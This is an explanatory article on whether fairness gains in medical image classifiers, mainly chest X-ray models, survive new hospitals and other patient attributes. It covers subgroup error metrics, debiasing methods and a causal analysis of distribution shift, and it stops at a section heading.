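# Whether fairness gains in medical image classifiers carry over to new datasets and other patient attributes

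## Medical image classifiers, subgroup error gaps and the methods meant to close them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a skin lesion or a picture of the retina, and estimates how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Such programs have matched specialists on some diagnostic tasks, but a classifier with good average results may miss far more disease in one group of patients than in another. Researchers look for such differences by comparing performance between patients who differ in a *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic such as age, sex, race or skin type. Patients who share one value of the attribute form a *subgroup*, and those who share values of several attributes, such as Black women, form an *intersectional subgroup*. A *fairness gap* is the difference between subgroups in a stated measure of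 performance, and *debiasing* is any change to data, training or outputs meant to shrink such a gap.

Some debiasing methods shrink error gaps between patient groups when tested on other patients from the hospital that supplied the training images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that these gains often don't carry over to new hospitals. Why they fail depends on what each method changes in the classifier and which kind of error it equalizes.

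### From labelled images to a decision

The main chest X-ray studies mostly use DenseNet-121, a neural network that passes an image through 121 layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a slightly more abstract set. The last set before the output is the network's internal *representation* of the image, and a final step converts it into a score *s* between 0 and 1.

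Developers usually start from a network that someone has already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then train it further on medical images that carry a label: *y* = 1 if the patient has the disease, *y* = 0 if not. For each image a loss function measures how bad the score is. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy,

$$\ell = -\big[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big],$$

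which is close to zero when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the score becomes confidently wrong. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss over the *n* training images as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

This formula does not distinguish between subgroups. If 3% of the images come from Asian patients, those images supply 3% of the terms in the sum, and a poor fit to them increases the sum only slightly.

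Developers keep two sets of patients out of training. They use one, the validation set, to tune the network and decide when to stop training, and the other for the final test. For example, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained one of their networks on 298,137 images from a Boston hospital, tuned it on 37,300 and tested it on 36,421, with no patient in more than one set. The network received only the images, and the researchers used age, sex, race and insurance type afterwards to sort the results.

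Someone has to choose a threshold τ, and the program flags the disease when its score is above τ. A lower threshold detects more patients who have the disease but also causes more false alarms. The right balance depends on the clinical use. Researchers with no particular use in mind often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Both Yang and colleagues and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did this.

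### Measuring a gap

The following invented counts describe a classifier that gives only three different scores, tested on 1,000 patients from each of two subgroups.

| Score | A, ill | A, healthy | B, ill | B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 225 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 450 | 80 | 720 |
| All | 400 | 600 | 200 | 800 |

The F1 rule sets the threshold at 0.5, where F1 is 0.72, rather than at 0.9, where it is 0.60, so the program flags everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. The *false-negative rate* is the share of ill patients it fails to flag: 50 of 400 (12.5%) in subgroup A and 80 of 200 (40%) in B. The *false-positive rate* is the share of healthy patients it flags: 25% in A and 10% in B. (The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is one minus the false-negative rate; specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.) B has the higher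 false-negative rate and A the higher false-positive rate, so which subgroup the program disadvantages depends on which error harms the patient more. The gap also changes with the threshold. At 0.9, the difference in false-negative rates grows from 27.5 to almost 34 percentage points.

*Equalized odds* requires both rates to be equal across subgroups. This means the prediction Ŷ must be independent of the subgroup G given the true diagnosis Y, written Ŷ ⊥ G | Y. In the example, both rates differ between the subgroups, so the program fails. *Demographic parity* requires an equal rate of positive predictions across subgroups, whatever the diagnosis. The program fails this test as well, because it flags 50% of A and 20% of B. A perfect classifier would also fail it, since 40% of A and 20% of B are ill.

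*Calibration by group* means that a score has the same meaning in every subgroup: of the patients given a risk of *p*, a share *p* have the disease. The example satisfies this exactly. At a score of 0.1, 50 of 500 patients in A and 80 of 800 in B are ill, which is 10% in both. At scores of 0.5 and 0.9, 50% and 90% of patients are ill in both groups.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*, doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A has an AUROC of 0.86 and B has 0.76.

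*Worst-group performance* is the figure for the subgroup that fares worst, here an AUROC of 0.76 or a false-negative rate of 40%. Some researchers prefer this figure to any gap as their standard of fairness, an approach called minimax or max-min fairness. Under this standard, the fairer of two models is the one whose worst-off subgroup does better. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) suggest in *MEDFAIR* that the standard suits diagnosis, where one patient's correct result takes nothing from another, and that equal performance matters more where patients compete for scarce resources such as intensive care beds.

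The example is calibrated but violates equalized odds because a classifier can satisfy both calibration by group and equalized odds (applied to the scores themselves) only if the disease is equally frequent in both subgroups or the classifier makes no errors. Under equalized odds, a given score is equally common among the ill of both subgroups, and equally common among the healthy of both. If the disease is more frequent in one subgroup, then by Bayes' rule patients with that score are more often ill in that subgroup, so the same score stands for two different risks.

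The conflict shows up in trained networks. Among the "No Finding" models of Yang and colleagues, those with a smaller fairness gap across age groups tended to have a larger gap in calibration error (correlation −0.85). Calibration figures for small subgroups need some caution, though. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out that the standard measure, expected calibration error, rises steadily as the test sample shrinks, so a model can look badly calibrated for a minority merely because the group is small.

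Most chest X-ray datasets carry a label called "No Finding", which is positive when none of the listed diseases is present. A false positive for this label is an ill patient classified as healthy, an error called *underdiagnosis*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues consider it potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a patient with the wrong disease label still sees a clinician, who may correct the mistake, while a patient labelled healthy moves to the back of a triage queue. Studies of underdiagnosis therefore compare false-positive rates for "No Finding" and false-negative rates for each disease between patient subgroups.

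### The chest X-ray datasets

Most of the evidence on whether fairness carries over comes from six public image datasets. The figures below are from Yang and colleagues, who excluded images without a recorded age or sex.

| Dataset | Place | Images | Attributes recorded | No Finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 357,167 | sex, age, race, insurance | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
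| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 222,792 | sex, age, race | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | sex, age | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM | Bethesda, US | 11,582 | sex, age | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | sex, age | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | sex, age | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

Effusion is fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Pneumothorax is almost a hundred times as common in SIIM as in PadChest. The patients also differ. Black patients account for 15.6% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 5.4% in CheXpert, and patients under 18 account for more than a fifth of the images in VinDr.

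The datasets also differ in less visible ways that matter for fairness. MIMIC-CXR records race and insurance type only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images lack this information. The NIH images come from a research hospital that admits only people with an illness it is studying. The NIH dataset also uses a different list of diseases from the one MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert share, so its "No Finding" label rules out different diseases.

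### How researchers found the gaps

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested whether the make-up of the training data mattered, using the NIH images and their 14 disease labels. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on men only, on women only, and on 25/75 and 50/50 mixtures, and tested each network on men and women separately. Every training set had 48,568 images and the same number of cases of each disease, so neither the amount of data nor disease frequency could explain a difference. They repeated the procedure on 20 random splits.

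Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. Averaged over all the diseases, performance was already significantly worse for a sex that made up 25% of the training images. More surprisingly, a network trained on equal numbers of images from each sex did about as well on women as one trained only on women, and about as well on men as one trained only on men. The pattern held for two other network designs and on the CheXpert dataset.

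Under-representation is one cause of a gap, but it cannot be the only one. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured gaps in unaltered datasets. For each disease label, it computed the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup true-positive rates, then averaged these differences over labels. In MIMIC-CXR, the average gap was 7 percentage points by sex, 10 by insurance type, 23 by race and 25 by age. For pneumonia, the race gap reached 44 points. But when the paper correlated each subgroup's gaps with its share of the patients who had each disease, only 6 of 33 correlations passed the paper's significance test. A network trained on three datasets together had smaller average gaps by sex and age than any network trained on one, though its age gap was still above 21 points.

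The study of underdiagnosis followed a year later. It used the same three datasets (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and NIH) and a pool of all three, with 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. In MIMIC-CXR, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher false-positive rates for "No Finding" in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rates were often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these subgroups. For example, the classifier wrongly labeled Hispanic women as healthy more often than white women.

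The subgroups with high underdiagnosis had low overdiagnosis, which suggests the program was biased towards labelling these patients healthy. More noise alone would have raised both kinds of error. NIH was the exception, with men and patients over 80 worst off, but its test set had only 37 "No Finding" images from patients over 80.

It is harder to say how much the networks themselves cause these gaps. The choice of measure can reverse which groups appear worse off. Women and younger patients had higher false-positive rates, but the share of their "No Finding" verdicts that were wrong tended to be lower, because fewer of them are ill. The labels are also a weak point, because a rule-based program extracted them from radiologists' reports. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, had a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that this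 program had marked "No Finding", and the mark was correct for 64.1% of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, which is evidence against such label errors causing the gaps by sex and race. It did differ by age and was lowest in patients over 80, the age group in which the networks were also worst at ranking patients.

The gaps have persisted in newer types of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model trained on images together with text had false-positive rates for "No Finding" that differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in MIMIC-CXR.

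### How debiasing methods work

The simplest remedy, *resampling*, follows directly from the experiment on sex imbalance. It draws images from small subgroups more often during training, so that every subgroup appears equally often. The network then minimizes the average of the subgroups' average losses, and the 3% subgroup counts as much as the 60% one. But resampling adds no new patients, so the network trains repeatedly on the same few images from the small subgroups.

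*GroupDRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimization, drops the average altogether. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimize the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

where $\hat P_g$ stands for the training images of group *g*. The same solution minimizes the worst loss over every possible mixture of the groups, because the worst mixture always consists of one group alone. This amounts to a guarantee, on the training data, against any change in the proportions of the groups. It offers none against a change within a group, such as a different X-ray machine. In practice the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high loss after each batch of images.

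GroupDRO can fail to improve worst-group accuracy in large networks because they can fit every training image perfectly. Once every group's training loss is near zero, the method has no gap left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and groups defined by hair colour and gender. ERM and GroupDRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, although ERM averaged 94.8% overall. With a strong penalty on large weights, which keeps the network from memorizing its training set, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%.

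A different line of attack goes for the representation. Networks can recover a patient's self-reported race, sex and age from an X-ray, and a network that can do so may use this information in place of signs of disease. *Adversarial* methods train the network to lose it. The standard one, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks (2015)*, where the aim was to hide which dataset an image belonged to; fairness research puts the patient's subgroup in the place of the dataset. The network has three parts: a feature extractor with weights θ_f that produces the representation, a disease classifier (θ_y) and a group classifier (θ_d), the last two both working from the representation. Training looks for a saddle point of the two losses,

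$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}(\theta_f,\theta_d).$$

Training adjusts the group classifier's weights to predict the subgroup as well as possible, and the feature extractor's weights to make that prediction fail while keeping the disease prediction good. The number λ sets how strongly the extractor is trained to make the subgroup prediction fail. A layer between the extractor and the group classifier makes this easy to run by leaving values unchanged on the forward pass and multiplying the gradient by −1 on the backward pass.

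If DANN succeeds completely, the representation has the same distribution in every subgroup, so any prediction computed from it satisfies demographic parity. This is a problem when the disease is more common in one subgroup. In the invented table, more of A is ill, so a representation that perfectly separated ill from healthy patients would have different distributions in A and B, and the adversarial term would penalize that difference.

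The class-conditional form, CDANN, avoids the difficulty by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches (2023)* describes the construction, which uses a separate group classifier for each diagnosis and one more for all patients together, with the diagnoses weighted to count equally. Leaving that last one aside, the objective becomes

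$$\min_{\theta_f,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_0,\theta_1}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{disease}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{c\in\{0,1\}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}^{\,Y=c}(\theta_f,\theta_c).$$

The goal is a representation Φ(X) of the image X that is independent of the patient's group G given the true label Y, written Φ(X) ⊥ G | Y. A prediction computed from such a representation satisfies equalized odds.

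*Disentanglement* methods also act on the representation, but they are meant to separate demographic information from disease information. The benchmark of Zong and colleagues includes two of them. Orthogonal Disentangled Representations (ODR) splits the representation into a part for the diagnosis and a part for the sensitive attribute, and forces the two to be orthogonal so that they overlap as little as possible. Entangle and Disentangle (EnD) inserts a bottleneck meant to hold back confounding information and let useful information through.

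*Output post-processing* leaves the trained network unchanged. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning (2016)* introduced the derived predictor, which depends only on the original score, the patient's subgroup and, if necessary, chance. For yes-or-no predictions and two subgroups, *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information (2019)* describes the method using four probabilities. A patient from subgroup *a* with original prediction *y* receives a positive prediction with probability $p_{y,a}$, and the four probabilities are chosen to minimize expected loss while satisfying equalized odds.

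To bring B's false-negative rate down from 40% to A's 12.5% in the invented table, the program would have to flag, at random, 550 of the 800 patients in B with a score of 0.1. It would find 55 more ill patients, but B's false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 72%. *Attainability and Optimality (2022)* proves that a predictor trained under the equalized-odds constraint on all available features does at least as well as one corrected after training.

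There are also practical objections to setting a separate threshold for each subgroup. The program needs each patient's subgroup as an input when it is used. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and that small intersectional subgroups have too few patients to set thresholds reliably.

The last family ignores subgroups entirely and aims at robustness in general. *Stochastic weight averaging* takes snapshots of the network's weights late in training, at every *c*-th step from step *m* on, and uses their mean:

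$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\theta_{m+ic}.$$

The averaged weights tend to lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to them raise the loss only slightly. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) refined the procedure by averaging the weights from every training step, starting when the validation loss stops falling and ending when it begins to rise. On five collections of non-medical images, its average accuracy on an unseen type of image was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ERM.

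Their theoretical argument bounds the error on new data by the sum of three terms: the worst training loss within a small radius of the chosen weights, the distance between the old and new data, and sampling error. Flatness lowers only the first term. The argument also assumes that images are labelled by the same rule everywhere, which the differing "No Finding" labels contradict. The bound applies to average error and does not guarantee anything about any subgroup.

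### Levelling down

*Levelling down* closes the gap between two subgroups by making the better-served one worse off. In the invented table, one line of code could do this by randomly cancelling 31% of the positive flags in subgroup A. Both subgroups would then have a false-negative rate of 40%, but 110 more ill patients would go undiagnosed and nobody in B would be better off. Ferrante and Echeveste give the extreme case of a classifier that replaces all its predictions with coin tosses, which makes it perfectly fair but useless. They note that in medicine, such an outcome can be seen as a breach of the duty to do no harm.

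Zhang and colleagues compared ERM with nine methods for training fairer classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The simple baselines included balanced resampling and training a separate model for each subgroup. None of the methods significantly beat balanced resampling on worst-group performance. For three methods that add an equalized-odds penalty to the loss, they gradually raised the penalty's weight, λ. The gaps in recall and specificity between ethnic groups went to zero, but only at values of λ where AUROC had dropped sharply and calibration had worsened for every group. No group improved on one measure at any value of λ without getting worse on another.

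Yang and colleagues got a more favourable result within MIMIC-CXR. For cardiomegaly, GroupDRO and DANN closed a 20-point gap in false-negative rate between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, with an AUROC similar to ERM's. The two teams' results may differ partly because Zhang and colleagues picked settings by worst-group AUROC, while Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest gap at a given overall AUROC. They also differ partly because AUROC does not capture some losses in performance, as Yang and colleagues' fairer models had lower precision and F1 scores for "No Finding" and effusion.

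## What it means for fairness to carry over to new data

Yang and colleagues closed the age gap for cardiomegaly among patients at the hospital that supplied the training images. Another hospital needs to know how large the gap would be among its own patients. Researchers call the data used to develop a classifier the *source* and the data it is later applied to the *target*. A test on held-out source patients is *in-distribution*, and a test on target patients is *out-of-distribution*. Any difference between source and target in patients, disease frequency, images or labelling is a *distribution shift*.

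"Fairness transfers" can mean that a classifier's performance gap between patient groups stays about the same size on new data, that a debiased classifier remains fairer than an ordinary one, or that many classifiers keep the same order when ranked by fairness. The same experiment can confirm one of these claims and refute another.

### Level, gain and ranking

The fairness gap of classifier *f* on the source, Δ_S(f), is subgroup 1's error rate minus subgroup 2's. The gap on the target, Δ_T(f), is defined the same way. Vertical bars denote absolute value.

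The *level* transfers if the gap stays as small on the target, give or take a tolerance ε:

$$|\Delta_T(f)| \le |\Delta_S(f)| + \varepsilon.$$

The *gain* transfers if the debiased classifier still has a smaller gap on the target than a classifier from ordinary training (ERM):

$$|\Delta_T(f_{\text{debiased}})| < |\Delta_T(f_{\text{ERM}})|.$$

The *ranking* transfers if classifiers with smaller source gaps also tend to have smaller target gaps, so that |Δ_S| and |Δ_T| have a clearly positive correlation across many classifiers.

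The following gaps, in percentage points, are invented.

| Classifier | Source gap | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | 12 |
| Debiased A | 2 | 8 |
| Debiased B | 3 | 7 |
| Debiased C | 4 | 6 |
| Debiased D | 5 | 5 |

Classifier A's fairness gap grows from 2 points on the original data to 8 on the target, so its level of fairness does not transfer. Its gain over the ordinary classifier does, although it shrinks from 8 points to 4. The level can also transfer without the gain. If both classifiers had 2-point gaps on the target, A's gap would be the same as on the original data, but it would no longer be smaller than the ordinary classifier's.

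All four debiased classifiers have smaller gaps than the ordinary one on the target data, but their ranking there is the reverse of their ranking on the source data. A developer who sees only source data and picks the classifier with the smallest gap will choose A, which has the largest gap of the four on the target. The correlation across all five classifiers is still 0.70 because the ordinary classifier has the largest gap on both datasets. A high correlation among ordinary and debiased classifiers together may therefore mean only that debiasing helps on average, which does not show which debiased classifier to choose. Yang and colleagues computed such correlations for many pairs of disease and attribute, with results as far apart as 0.98 for effusion by age and −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race.

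Most theory concerns the level. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines how large ε can get in the inequality above. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) instead calls a classifier ε-fair on a dataset if its gap there is at most ε. A hospital would probably prefer this ceiling, since a classifier with a 20-point gap on both datasets would still satisfy the inequality. Neither kind of guarantee shows whether the gain carries over. If a theorem rules out growth of more than 10 points in the gap, classifier A's gap may still reach 12 points on the target while the ordinary classifier's drops to 5.

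In real classifiers, both the level of fairness and gains in fairness have failed to carry over to new data. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy difference between age groups was 1.05 points in the US data and 12.86 in the Colombian data. Only the level failed to carry over here, because nobody had debiased the classifier and so there was no fairness gain.

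The other example uses health records. A model used data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay would exceed three days. The source data came from a Boston hospital's general intensive care units and the target data from its cardiac units. Without correction, accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both. Post-processing for equalized odds by age reduced the difference to 0.8 points on the source but increased it to 11.4 points on the target. The equalized-odds gap on the target also rose, from 0.05 to 0.16.

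In all of these comparisons, the classifier is tested unchanged on the target data. Some papers instead use "transferring fairness" to mean adapting a classifier with target data. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, for example, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) train on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Fairness achieved this way is not evidence that the classifier would have stayed fair without adaptation.

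### Where the target gap comes from

Each subgroup's error rate on the target equals its error rate on the source plus some change. Writing δ₁ and δ₂ for the changes in the two subgroups and subtracting one error rate from the other gives

$$\Delta_T = \Delta_S + \delta_1 - \delta_2.$$

The target gap is the source gap, Δ_S, plus the change in subgroup 1's error, δ₁, minus the change in subgroup 2's, δ₂. Yang and colleagues use this decomposition to trace how gaps arise at a new hospital. Because it is arithmetic, it holds under any shift and for any measure with one value per subgroup and dataset. Debiasing on the source acts directly on Δ_S, but it reduces the target gap only if any increase it causes in δ₁ − δ₂ is smaller than the reduction in Δ_S.

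Their worked example is an ordinary classifier for "No Finding", trained on CheXpert and applied to MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, the rates of underdiagnosis (false positives) were almost the same for women and men. On MIMIC-CXR the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points to the disadvantage of women:

$$0.1 + 3.9 - 0.8 = 3.2.$$

Yang and colleagues give the source gap as −0.1 points in both the published paper and its preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). If that meant women minus men, the target gap would be 3.0, and rounding is unlikely to explain the mismatch with the reported target gap. The figures add up if the source gap was +0.1, so the printed figure is probably men minus women. The sign matters little in practice because the source gap was not statistically significant.

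Almost the whole target gap in this example comes from the unequal effect of the shift, so a method that only shrinks the source gap could have reduced the target gap by at most a tenth of a point. Some of the increase may come from the threshold rather than from the new patients and images. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset, and "No Finding" is four times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert. The decomposition doesn't explain why the error rose more for women, which depends on how the data for each sex differed between the two hospitals.

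### Hard cases

A gap can stay small even though every subgroup gets worse. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of ill women and 22% of ill men on the source, and 45% and 47% on the target. The gap is 2 points on both, so its level transfers perfectly, but the classifier misses almost half of all ill patients on the target. The gain can also carry over when debiasing makes both subgroups worse off. The target gaps of 12 and 8 points in the table could come from false-negative rates of 30% and 42% under ordinary training and 45% and 53% after debiasing, in which case both subgroups would be better off with the ordinary classifier.

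In the extreme case, a classifier can have an equalized-odds gap of zero by giving everyone the same answer. To guard against this, An and colleagues also report the variance of accuracy across groups formed by diagnosis and attribute together. A classifier that flags every patient is right about all of the ill and none of the healthy, so the variance is high. A classifier that guesses by coin toss would still have low variance, however, because it is right half the time in every group. The worst subgroup's AUROC would be 0.5 for either classifier, which would reveal the failure. For less extreme cases, studies need to report the worst subgroup's error rates on the target dataset alongside the gap.

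*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) avoids the problem by defining fairness through causal pathways instead of gaps. A domain expert first decides which causal pathways in the data are unfair. The fairest classifier is then the one that performs best on a dataset, possibly hypothetical, without those pathways. This turns every fairness problem into a distribution shift problem, but the answer depends on the expert's causal diagram.

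A gap can also stay the same size while the disadvantage moves to another subgroup. In the intensive care example of Schrouff and colleagues, the uncorrected model's accuracy gap by age was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac units. Schumann and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both define gaps by absolute values, so under their definitions this gap would not have changed. With two subgroups, a signed gap would show a reversal from +7 to −7 as a 14-point change. With more than two, researchers have to report which subgroup is worst off in each dataset. The shift in disadvantage may also help explain why the age correction backfired, since a correction that favours patients aged 45 to 64 would widen the gap in the cardiac units, where they already do better.

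If the target dataset doesn't record the attribute, nobody can measure the gap. Of the chest X-ray datasets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so any direct test of whether racial fairness carries over between them is limited to two US hospitals, however many datasets a study uses. Much of the theory, including *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), instead assumes that developers know the target patients' attributes but not their diagnoses. They can then compare how often the classifier flags each subgroup, which is enough to check demographic parity, but they can't compute a false-negative rate.

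Comparing patients by recorded attributes may also miss the largest gaps. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for subgroups without using patient records and found some with sensitivities ranging from 0.10 to 0.98. Among the recorded demographic groups, the largest disparity was for Black patients, whose sensitivity was 0.13 above average. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a search tends to find bigger differences than a fixed list of groups does. Still, a small gap by sex, age and race on the target dataset does not rule out a large gap between unrecorded groups.

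The last difficulty arises when the source and target datasets divide the attribute differently. Yang and colleagues compare patients aged 80 to 100 with those aged 18 to 40. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses three bands: under 40, 40 to 64, and 65 or over. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of ill patients under 40, 18% of those aged 65 to 79, and 30% of those aged 80 or over. Suppose also that there are three times as many ill patients aged 65 to 79 as aged 80 or over. The gap between the youngest and oldest bands is 20 points if patients aged 80 or over have their own band, and 11 points if everyone aged 65 or over shares one. A study that used the separate band on the source and the shared band on the target would report that the gap had almost halved, even though the classifier's miss rate at each age had not changed.

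Categories with the same name can also mean different things in different datasets. In the dermatology data of Schrouff and colleagues, clinicians recorded most patients' sex in the source dataset, while patients reported their own in the target dataset. The race category "Other" covers 20.3% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 27.8% in CheXpert, and may not contain the same mix of people in both. Researchers have to sort both datasets into the same categories before comparing gaps, and a category such as "Other" may have no counterpart.

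### Transfer between attributes

Whether a correction for sex also helps patients grouped by race is a separate question, because it can arise without new data. Schumann and colleagues treat it as a form of domain transfer in which the sensitive attribute changes but the dataset may stay the same. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes (2023)* uses the terms "considered" for the attribute a method targets and "unconsidered" for any other attribute.

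The three claims also apply across patient attributes. If a classifier is debiased for sex and then tested by race on the same dataset, the level transfers if its race gap is as small as its sex gap. The gain transfers if its race gap is smaller than that of an ordinary classifier. The ranking transfers if, across many classifiers, a smaller sex gap predicts a smaller race gap.

The level is the least useful of these because different attributes start with different gaps. In CheXclusion's MIMIC-CXR results, for example, the race gap was far larger than the sex gap. The difference between the best- and worst-served subgroups also tends to grow with the number of subgroups, and race usually has more categories than sex. The gain is a better test. Suppose ordinary training leaves a sex gap of 6 points and a race gap of 14, and debiasing for sex reduces them to 1 and 11. The level has not transferred,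 but the gain has. If the race gap instead rises to 17, debiasing for sex has harmed patients along an attribute that the developers may never have checked.

The dataset and the attribute can also change together. For example, developers might debias a classifier for sex using one hospital's data, and another hospital might then test it for gaps between racial groups. To find out where a fairness gain was lost, researchers need to measure the sex and race gaps of both the debiased and the ordinary classifier on the original and new datasets.

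A classifier with no gap by sex or by race can still have gaps between intersectional subgroups. Suppose it misses 30% of ill Black women and ill white men but only 10% of ill Black men and ill white women, with equal numbers of ill patients in all four subgroups. It then misses 20% of ill patients in each sex and each race, so the gaps by sex and by race are both zero, but the intersectional gap is 20 points.

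## How the kind of shift decides whether a fairness gap survives

A shift can raise one subgroup's error more than another's, depending on whether the target hospital differs in its mix of patients, the share of them who are ill, or the images themselves. A rise in disease frequency alone cannot change a gap in false-negative rates if the threshold stays the same, but a new scanner can create a large gap.

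### A causal graph with an arrow for each change

Schrouff and colleagues represent the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their graph for diagnosis from images connects the sensitive attributes A, the disease Y and the image X. Arrows run from A to Y because disease frequency varies with age and sex, from A to X because anatomy also varies with them, and from Y to X because the disease leaves visible signs. They add an environment variable S, which is 0 in the source data and 1 in the target data. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's distribution, given its direct causes, differs between the two datasets.

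An arrow S → A means the mix of patients is different, such as an older population. S → Y means patients with the same attributes have the disease more or less often, or the hospital assigns labels differently. S → X means patients with the same attributes and disease produce different images, perhaps because the hospital uses a different camera.

Two conditions, which come from *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* by Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), then decide what carries over. For a classifier with inputs V, the demographic parity gap stays the same if

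$$V \perp S \mid A,$$

and the equalized odds gap stays the same if

$$V \perp S \mid Y, A.$$

For an image classifier, V is the image. Under the first condition, each subgroup's images have the same distribution at both hospitals, so an unchanged classifier flags the same share of them. The second condition requires this match among patients with the same diagnosis. Images of ill women must have the same distribution at both hospitals, as must those of healthy women, ill men and healthy men. Each subgroup's true-positive and false-positive rates then carry over, and so do any gaps between subgroups.

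Reading the graph with one arrow at a time gives the following results.

| What changes | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mix only (S → A) | stays the same | stays the same |
| Disease frequency only (S → Y) | can change | stays the same |
| Images only (S → X) | can change | can change |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If a new camera raises the false-negative rate by 10 points in every subgroup, the gap doesn't change, even though the second condition fails. A developer can't assume the increase will be equal across subgroups without measuring it.

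The first row of the table also applies only if A includes every attribute whose mix has changed. Suppose sex is the only attribute in the graph, and the women at the target hospital are older than those at the source. The images of healthy women then differ between the hospitals, and the change in patient mix acts like an arrow from S to X. Wide age bands cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

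The way patients enter a dataset can have a similar effect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) represents this with arrows into S, meaning that a patient's chance of being in the source data depends on the variables where the arrows start. For example, MIMIC-CXR records race only for patients admitted to intensive care. If their images show more advanced disease, a gap between racial groups in that dataset may not match the gap in an outpatient clinic, even if both use identical machines.

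### A worked example: more disease, then a new scanner

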